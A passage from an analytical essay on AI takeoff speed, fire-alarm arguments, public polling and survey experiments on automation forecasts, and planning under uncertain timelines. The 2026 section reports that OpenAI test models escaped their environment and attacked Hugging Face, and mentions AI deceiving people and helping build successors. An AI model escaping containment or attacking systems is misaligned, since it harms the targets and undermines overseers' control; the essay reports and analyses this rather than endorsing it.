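Yudkowsky doubts that gradual change will alert people. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he starts from a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

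Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by removing this embarrassment. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so anyone can walk out without looking foolish. He predicts that no sign will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks, because sceptics can respond to any advance by saying that the task was easier to automate than people had thought. People learned this about chess, as well as something about AI, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

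Even the people closest to an invention can badly misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these examples because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts make such mistakes.

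Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agrees that people play down danger to avoid embarrassment, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome that embarrassment. Real fire alarms often fail to overcome it. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang and people sitting with actors stayed in their seats. When people do leave, it is often because the alarm wakes them, the noise is unbearable or someone in authority tells them to go.

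Grace thinks concern about most risks builds through evidence, discussion and a few people willing to look foolish first. In the 1970s a small number of biologists began to worry about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Other scientists disagreed throughout, but the field still held a conference at Asilomar in California and accepted limits on the research. Concern about the ozone layer also started with a few researchers. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported their theory, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible.

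A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that people rarely coordinate before a disaster, and gave Covid-19, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and global warming as examples. These are compatible with Grace's examples, which show that societies sometimes act on ambiguous evidence and so don't always wait for an alarm. The commenter's examples show that societies often act too late or do too little. Neither list is a random sample, and people more readily remember disasters that happened than those that somebody prevented.

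The history of the ozone layer also shows how hard it is to attribute a response to one cause. In March 1985, after years of accumulating evidence, governments signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of a dramatic hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on binding limits. Gradual evidence led governments to start negotiating before the hole was reported, but it is less clear what would have happened without the hole.

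Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance, when caution isn't embarrassing, how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. Governments or companies could do this for AI by agreeing in advance how to respond to a particular test result. That would turn a gradual trend into a yes-or-no event, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest people would take more seriously. This would be easier to arrange in a slow takeoff, but somebody would still have to choose the test and enforce the response.

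### Concern about AI in 2026

Concern about AI hasn't simply risen with its capabilities. In 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI didn't sign, and critics came to dismiss people who warned of extinction as "doomers". In January 2026 Amodei wrote that alarm, often expressed in exaggerated language, had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then given way to enthusiasm about AI's opportunities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He thought the world was by then considerably closer to real danger. The normalisation argument predicts this fading of concern as AI improves.

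Over the next eight months, concern returned. In June, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited and that many people called the incident a warning shot.

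On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for just over two weeks.

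Part of this fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument well. Amodei said that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could study something closer to the real problem. He also said that since May Anthropic had seen early signs of AI helping to build its own successors. On this account, rising capabilities made the danger visible, which persuaded the people watching most closely.

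But Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as his other reason. In the resignation statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon also said that warning shots like this one had made agreements between American AI companies more viable. The attack sounds much more like a focusing event. Smaller, earlier signs had less effect. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its models were doing, beginning in late May.

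One year isn't enough to tell whether the capability gains or the incident mattered more, because they weren't independent. Weaker models couldn't have carried out the attack, so the capability gains helped cause both the incident and the concern. The incident may also have alarmed people more because they had already seen how fast AI was improving. Separating the two effects would require a similar incident in a year when AI had barely improved, or a year of similar progress without an incident. The order of events helps only a little. Amodei was already worried in June and called for a slowdown in September, but AI also progressed for three more months between those dates.

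The year 2026 may also be better evidence of how people respond to rapid change than to gradual change, because the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss began that February. The moving baseline offers one explanation of the whole period: alarm rose when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared suddenly, faded as people got used to steady improvement, and returned when progress accelerated. But this explanation rests on a single rise, fall and return of alarm, and politics and the AI business also changed over those years.

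Yudkowsky was right that people would dispute the signs. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes one expert who saw the incident as proof of catastrophic risk. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling it a loss of human control, saying the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, with faulty incentives and inadequate containment. The heads of the leading companies still supported a slowdown a few weeks later, which favours Grace's view that people can act before they agree on what has happened. Alberto, of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued that the incidents made safety problems real to people, whether the cause was uncontrollable AI or ordinary negligence.

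Governments were harder to persuade. Alberto reports that President Trump initially rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. Even if everyone had become worried, each government could still have feared falling behind the other. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's comparison with climate change is less encouraging here, because countries have found it hard to agree on limits that are costly to follow alone, even though many people support climate action and governments spend a great deal on it.

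## What people think when told that change is near

Most of the people who called for a slowdown in September 2026 build AI or study it, and had seen it improve firsthand. Most other people hear about it through forecasts that machines will be able to do most jobs by a certain date. A 2024 experiment found little support for the assumption, held by many advocates, that a nearer date makes people worry more and demand more from their governments.

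### Why a nearer date might matter

The assumption has some basis in construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began developing in the late 1990s. According to the theory, people construe, or mentally picture, distant events in abstract terms and near ones in detail. For example, someone might think of a wedding as a celebration when it is a year away, but think about shoes, trains and where to park the day before. Events also seem distant if they happen in another country, happen to strangers or are unlikely.

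Someone who hears that AI will replace office workers in 2060 may therefore think vaguely about the future of work, but if the date is two years away, they may think about their own job and mortgage. Thinking in this detail should worry them more and so make them support policies that would protect them.

The last step is doubtful even if the theory is right. People tend to think about the purpose of a distant policy and the practical difficulties of a near one. If a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, were due to start in 2060, people might think of it as the end of poverty, but if it were due in two years they might think of a tax rise and a new government office. A nearer date could make people more worried about losing their jobs without making them more supportive of the remedy.

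### Menon and Zhang's experiment

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and published the results in the *Journal of Politics* as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many professions, including software engineering, teaching, nursing and clerical work in law. The text gave the date as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group got no date.

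Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They rated how much they worried about losing work, and gave their views on a basic income, limits on automation, money for retraining and more funding for AI research.

Participants who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but giving a nearer date didn't change their estimates much. It also generally didn't make them more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found that the forecasts had modestly increased concern about unemployment but hadn't changed views on policy.

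The effect on worry in each group is less clear. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The article's abstract reports no general increase from shorter timelines. All three statements can be true if the 2026 and 2030 forecasts raised worry by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Both accounts report the same result for policy.

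These results don't show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a forecast had to shift the average answer by about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) for the effect to be statistically significant. Suppose the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 and the 2026 forecast by 0.09. Only the 2060 result would be significant, but the difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Combining the forecast groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09, which helps explain why the combined result was clearer.

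The sample is also too small for the policy results to rule out small effects. If half the public supports a policy, a comparison of two groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a forecast's effect only if the forecast changes support by at least about eight percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that a near date does not greatly change opinion, but it could easily have missed a shift of three points, which might matter in a close vote.

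### Disbelief, familiarity or stubbornness

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more credible. In March 2024, a text predicting that AI might replace nurses by 2026 could easily have seemed absurd. AI hasn't replaced people across those professions in 2026, so people who doubted the forecast were right. Company heads have also made near-term forecasts. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said AI would take over most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. By June 2026, both had moved their dates back.

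But many Americans already expected powerful AI very soon. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, runs a national survey called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). In 2023 the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. In a pilot study described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, conducted years before ChatGPT, participants gave a median probability of 44% that such AI would exist by 2027. If people already expected AI by about 2026, they learned nothing new from the forecast.

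Disbelief and familiarity are opposite explanations of the same result, and each could be true of different people. The AIMS figures are hard to interpret because the survey didn't define its terms. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) gives the questions, in which people only had to guess how many years away each kind of AI was. Someone might think "general" AI means a chatbot that can discuss anything, expect it within two years, and still not expect a machine to do their job. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask participants what date they expected before showing them a forecast, and afterwards ask whether they believed it. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the experts.

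Menon and Zhang also describe beliefs about automation as "stubborn", and earlier research partly supports this. GovAI's *Trend across time* found that Americans didn't expect disruption to the labour market to increase with time. If people have no clear sense that automation builds up over the years, being told a different date for it may mean little to them. In three earlier experiments, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), Zhang found that making people more aware of automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Nor did it make them less hostile to globalisation, as it might have if they had started blaming machines instead of foreign competition.

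Beliefs about jobs have changed since then, even if a paragraph about what experts think isn't enough to change them. Fortune reports that 70% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

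### Stronger messages than a date

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a study from the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, though reading a short text is a weak substitute for living through technological change. A pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. An optimistic version predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and a balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

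The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects are larger than those the near dates seem to have had, but the two experiments don't contradict each other. Had Menon and Zhang asked the same yes-or-no question, they would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true 6.7-point shift. Battiston and colleagues also asked a vaguer question. Agreeing that politicians should do something about AI is easier than supporting a basic income, which has a cost and known opponents.

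When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, and probably for regulation and education too. Reading about the subject may have made people want some response without making them favor a particular one. About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered another survey, and the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention. Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have drawn participants' attention to other political issues.

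Showing people the threat AI poses to their work may change their attitudes more than telling them when it will arrive. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. In terms of construal level theory, the videos made AI seem less remote by making it seem certain and personal, though they gave no date.

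Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found a similar association among workers, who were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI if they used it for more hours a week. The fear was concentrated among those who used AI for the main part of their job, such as programming, rather than for tasks like drafting text. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn what AI can replace by using it, well before anyone loses a job. Another possible explanation is that AI is better at the jobs of the people who use it most, so they have more to fear whether or not they learn anything from using it.

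A message test from August 2026 suggests that incidents also persuade people more than forecasts do. The research firm Engagious (2026) first tried to convince Americans that AI posed catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The firm then replaced the warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face and reported a sizeable persuasive effect, as the idea of focusing events would predict. But news of the attack also spread between the two rounds, which may have contributed to the effect.

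Nobody appears to have repeated Menon and Zhang's experiment in 2026. Their participants answered a year after GPT-4's release, before AI could attack another company's computers or solve open problems in mathematics. A forecast of mass automation in two years would probably seem less absurd now, but it would also be less surprising because people have heard so many similar ones. A new experiment might find a larger effect or an even smaller one, so the old result may not show how people generally respond to near dates.

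### What people think of the pace

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

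In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said the pace was too fast. The 15-point difference between that result and the 2026 figure does not show that 15% of Americans changed their minds, as two other polls from 2026 help explain: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an Economist poll by YouGov (2026). The last column of the table gives the "too fast" share among people who gave an opinion.

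| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Sentience Institute) | 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers, while nearly a fifth of people in the AIMS survey were uncertain. Leaving out those without an opinion reduces the increase between the two from 15 points to five. With the same adjustment, the increase between AIMS and Pew is still 15 points. The adjustment isn't perfect, because people who would normally answer "not sure" may choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. Opinion has probably shifted towards "too fast" since 2023,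 but we can't tell from these polls by how much.

Small differences in wording matter too. YouGov's figure was 65% at the start of June, but a similar question three weeks earlier had produced 71%. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of respondents supported government regulation to slow AI, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposing it instead. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have tended to agree with whichever statement they saw. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* adds that AI is a varied and shifting concept. Even an identical question would have been about different technology in 2023 and 2026.

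The best evidence about trends comes from surveys that repeat the same question. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following August. It then hardly changed, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, although AI improved greatly. This fits the idea that people get used to steady change. But the question only measures which feeling is stronger, so it would miss growing worry among people who were already more concerned than excited. Answers to Pew's question about jobs did become more pessimistic over nearly the same period.

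The alarm of summer 2026 had no clear effect on polls about the pace of AI. AP-NORC began interviewing less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, and about as many people said "too fast" as in Pew's February poll. The two polls asked different questions, which could hide a small increase. Still, most of the public thought AI was moving too fast well before the people building it publicly agreed.

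Divisions by party and age are less clear. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov had found a much smaller gap in June, with 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents. Between the two polls, Trump rejected the slowdown, which may have influenced his supporters, but the difference might also come from the wording or how each pollster classified voters.

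Poll results on age conflict. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. But YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older people. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* also reports that people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say AI is moving too fast, at 79%. Younger people's views may be changing quickly. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025, the largest increase of any age group.

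Surveys in other rich countries have found similar views. The Minderoo Foundation (2026) surveyed 2,010 Australians in January 2026, and almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast. In a British survey, *UK Compass*, 65% said it was developing too fast. In a multi-country poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about AI, with those in the United States and Canada the most negative, while views in developing countries were markedly different. The majority views in Australia, Britain and America therefore can't be taken to represent opinion worldwide.

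These polls don't show what people mean by "too fast". The Minderoo Foundation asked about the introduction of AI, which is closer to diffusion, while AP-NORC asked about its development. Respondents may have been thinking of the speed of laboratory research, the arrival of chatbots in their children's schools or the number of AI features on their phones. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he feared self-driving trucks would take his job. A science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons was worried about its effects on children. Pausing the training of larger models might not address either concern.

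Most people who say AI is advancing too quickly don't seem to mean that it is about to destroy humanity. In YouGov's poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. So at least about two-thirds of those who thought AI was advancing too quickly didn't agree with the prediction. They may still have taken the danger seriously, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would also have disagreed. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

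### From opinion to demands and votes

Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why AI had played so little part in politics when so many people were worried about it. Among participants in their study who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Yet parties in Europe and the United States said little about AI in their platforms or on social media.

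To measure commitment as well as opinion, the researchers put three real petitions on Change.org, matching the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements. About 43% of participants said they would sign one. They got a link to their chosen petition at the end of the survey, and only about 3% of the sample signed, roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The polling company wouldn't allow the link to appear earlier, and some people must have lost interest by then. Battiston and colleagues note that 3% of the American population would still be 6.8 million signatures. Even so, the gap suggests a lot of the support in ordinary polls is shallow.

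None of the statements made people more willing to act. The optimistic one reduced the share willing to sign any petition by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic one persuaded more people that the government should intervene, but it had no significant effect on the share willing to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad.

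One reason may be that many people don't have firm views about AI for a politician to mobilise. Most of the fall in willingness to sign came from participants who had expressed no clear opinion earlier. Others became less sure of what they already believed. Each statement, whether optimistic or pessimistic, mainly affected people who held the opposite view. Knowledge was limited too, as only 24% of the control group picked the correct description of how language models work from three options, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

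Battiston and colleagues think this explains why parties stayed quiet. Populist parties benefit from issues that divide people sharply, and AI mostly pushed people towards the middle. Mainstream parties could offer redistribution or regulation, but the pessimistic statement didn't increase support for those any more than the other statements did. And parties can't tell which voters to appeal to as long as it's unclear who will gain and who will lose from AI.

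*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found more division when it surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expected AI to help and harm. A significant share saw it as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, and these beliefs already followed party lines. The two studies measured different things, since Battiston and colleagues called opinion less polarised when fewer people chose the extreme petitions, which can happen even while Democrats and Republicans move apart.

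In the backlash study, people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses to policies that would help workers adapt. Anelli and colleagues' videos similarly changed support for restrictions but not for redistribution. Worried voters may therefore be more willing to ask for slower change than for compensation. Menon and Zhang's forecasts didn't increase support for limits on automation, but their participants had read only a prediction.

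Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in February that registered voters also preferred rules on AI even if those rules might make America lose its lead. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half of adults considered competition with China a very or extremely important aim of AI policy, although Trump had cited China as his reason for rejecting a slowdown. Like a promise to sign a petition, these answers didn't require people to give anything up.

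Before the November 2026 midterm elections, voters worried about the pace of AI had no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but this had hardly helped the Democrats. Only 23% trusted them more than the Republicans on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reached a similar conclusion from its own survey, and argued that either party could gain by convincing people it had the right approach.

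AI did enter the campaign through data centres, the buildings that house the computers it runs on. The Associated Press reported that they had become prominent in major races. In YouGov's poll, 60% opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Annenberg, which counted neutral answers separately, found 49% opposed, 21% in support and 30% neutral. A data centre has a specific location, and local officials can refuse permission for it. In construal level theory's terms, it is about as near as AI gets, so it makes sense that people would organise against a data centre before a forecast about AI.

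Votes on data centres are poor evidence of what people think about the speed of AI, because communities also object to the energy costs and other local effects. Someone who voted against a new site may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bill, and might be content for the company to build it two hundred miles away, which wouldn't slow AI.

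## How expected speed changes preparation

Nearer dates hardly changed what Menon and Zhang's participants wanted from their government, but planners find dates harder to ignore. A safety researcher needs some view of how fast AI will change to choose a problem, as does a foundation deciding how quickly to spend its money or a ministry deciding whether a ten-year programme is worth starting.

### Why researchers might plan for the less likely case

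Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise pushing for a slow takeoff but aiming early safety research at a fast one. This advice can be right even if a fast takeoff is unlikely. Suppose people will do 10 units of safety work in total if takeoff is fast and 1,000 if it is slow, and that every doubling of the total adds the same amount of value.

One more unit is then worth 1/10 in a fast takeoff and 1/1,000 in a slow one. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, a unit aimed at it has an expected value of 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.01, while a unit aimed at a slow takeoff has one of 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 0.0009. Preparing for the fast case is therefore about 11 times as valuable, and it remains the better choice unless the probability of a fast takeoff is below about 1%.

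The advantage disappears if enough people follow the advice. Once they have added about 100 units to the original 10, another unit is worth the same in either case. The advantage also depends on the assumption that the value of research grows logarithmically. If safety research instead achieves little until several hundred units have accumulated, an eleventh unit is almost worthless. Some work, such as training new researchers, helps at either speed and doesn't require choosing between them.

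The calculation takes the chance of a fast takeoff as given, which is a mistake for anyone whose decisions could change it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear design, so a researcher who assumed a fast takeoff would oppose it. But an opaque system might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Suppose neuromorphic AI raises the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 60% in a fast takeoff and from 10% to 15% in a slow one. If it also cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 10%, the overall risk falls from 30% to about 20%, even though neuromorphic AI is more dangerous at either speed.

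Shlegeris thinks the expected speed also changes what research is useful. In a fast takeoff, people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the relevant work, so they should try to solve the technical problems themselves. In a slow takeoff, many more people will join them later, and most of these people will be less worried. Companies will try the obvious methods anyway, such as using current AI systems to help check later ones, so early researchers should look for problems that companies will neglect. To find them, researchers need to predict how companies will behave as well as how AI will.

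Adding researchers may not make up for a late start, because some research has to happen in sequence and good ideas take time to spread. Geologists, for example, took decades to accept plate tectonics. If the necessary research takes eleven years regardless of how many people work on it, and takeoff lasts ten, researchers who wait for takeoff to begin will finish a year too late.

### Planning for many possible dates

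Ord has since argued that planners should prepare for a wide range of dates rather than pick a short or a long timeline. Even forecasters known for early dates are very uncertain. In 2026 Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to a hundred years away.

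With a range this wide, slow projects can still be worthwhile. A book might take five years to write, publish and influence anyone. Ord gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. It would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do twice as much good as a quicker project. Ord also accepts the case for quick work, because few people work on AI safety now and more probably will later.

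The best date to plan for may depend on what someone has to offer. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It recommends that well-placed researchers who can start immediately plan for 2027, and that funders plan for a date closer to 2035. A researcher can change projects within weeks, but it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The paper tentatively suggests 2045 for people trying to improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover.

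These recommendations rest partly on guesses about how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Two contributors each estimated this by multiplying four probabilities, including the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power. For 2027, one got 0.21 and the other 0.044. Both estimates were higher for 2035, by 29% and 54%. But the 29% advantage would have vanished if the more optimistic contributor had put the chance of good values prevailing in 2035 at 50% instead of 65%, so the list of considerations is more useful than the dates.

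### What governments can put off

A government that expects AI to solve a problem later has a reason not to work on it now. Searching for new drugs by hand, for instance, makes less sense if AI will soon do it far better. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, but would start work early if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- **Will the problem arrive before AI can help with it?** A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. More capable AI couldn't then restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.
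- **Will the chance to solve it disappear first?** Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.
- **Can early work bring AI's help sooner, improve it or spread it more widely?** British and American civil servants who handle sensitive matters can't easily use the best models available to the public.

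Expected speed determines how early slow work has to begin. Suppose a treaty takes six years to negotiate and AI can't shorten the process. If takeoff lasts ten years, diplomats can start when it does and finish four years before it ends. If it lasts two years, they have to start four years before takeoff begins to finish by its end.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. But the winner would have little reason to keep the promise, and the loser might be too weak to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries.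 This would make it harder for any one of them to act alone, but it wouldn't reassure China.

Officials who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have less reason to negotiate over superintelligence and more reason to build general resilience. Some measures make sense whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, including security testing for hospitals and power grids, which Narayanan and Kapoor support. Civil servants will need training and secure systems either way. Rules for dividing up the solar system's resources are much harder to justify to someone who expects slow change.

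*How I Approach AI Policy* argues for focusing on "no regrets" measures, which are worth having whether or not transformative AI arrives. Its author, who helped shape the US government's AI Action Plan, expects transformative AI between about 2029 and 2035 but doesn't want to base laws on that guess, because laws are hard to undo. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would have defined the models it covered partly by the computing power used to train them. According to the essay, that threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

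The author opposed SB 1047 but promised to reconsider if models became able to reflect on and correct their reasoning. OpenAI's o1 model met that condition, and the author supported a successor bill, SB 53, a year later. The promise resembles Grace's idea of deciding in advance what should set off an alarm. One reader of the essay objected that waiting clarifies which laws are wise but may make them harder to pass, because AI politics will become more populist and more entangled with corporate interests.

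A strict no-regrets rule would also forbid insurance. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion, achieves nothing if change is slow, and prevents $20 billion of harm if change is fast. With a 10% chance of fast change, it prevents $2 billion of harm on average. A government should buy it, even though there is a 90% chance that it will regret the expense.

### What interest rates reveal about investors

Economists have looked at interest rates for evidence of what investors expect from AI, because investors have money at stake. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting advanced AI soon should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon.

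In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the expected growth of consumption and the annual chance of extinction. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is about 3%. If people expect 10% growth instead, the rate rises to about 11%, and a 5% annual chance of extinction would add five percentage points. Real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating it.

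Later evidence links good news about AI progress to lower interest rates rather than higher ones. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

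According to the standard model, after an average release investors either expected consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or thought the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, had fallen by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is an obvious reaction to a better AI model, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might make wealthy people richer, and they might put much of the gain into safe bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

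Other models give widely different results, depending on their assumptions. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), which allows for differences between households, economic growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household that is 10% richer when transformative AI arrives will control 10% more of the AI labour that replaces human workers. Households therefore compete to own capital and lend only at high rates. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Because all households save more, none gains an advantage over the others, and they all have less to spend in the meantime.

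Low rates are poor evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI if expecting it can push rates either to almost zero or to 16%. The falls in yields around model releases are better evidence that investors take AI seriously, but they don't show what investors think it will do. Thirty releases is a small sample, and yields began to fall before the release dates, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. But the pattern persisted when Andrews and Farboodi allowed for other economic news and left out the most influential releases.

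### Savers, workers and students

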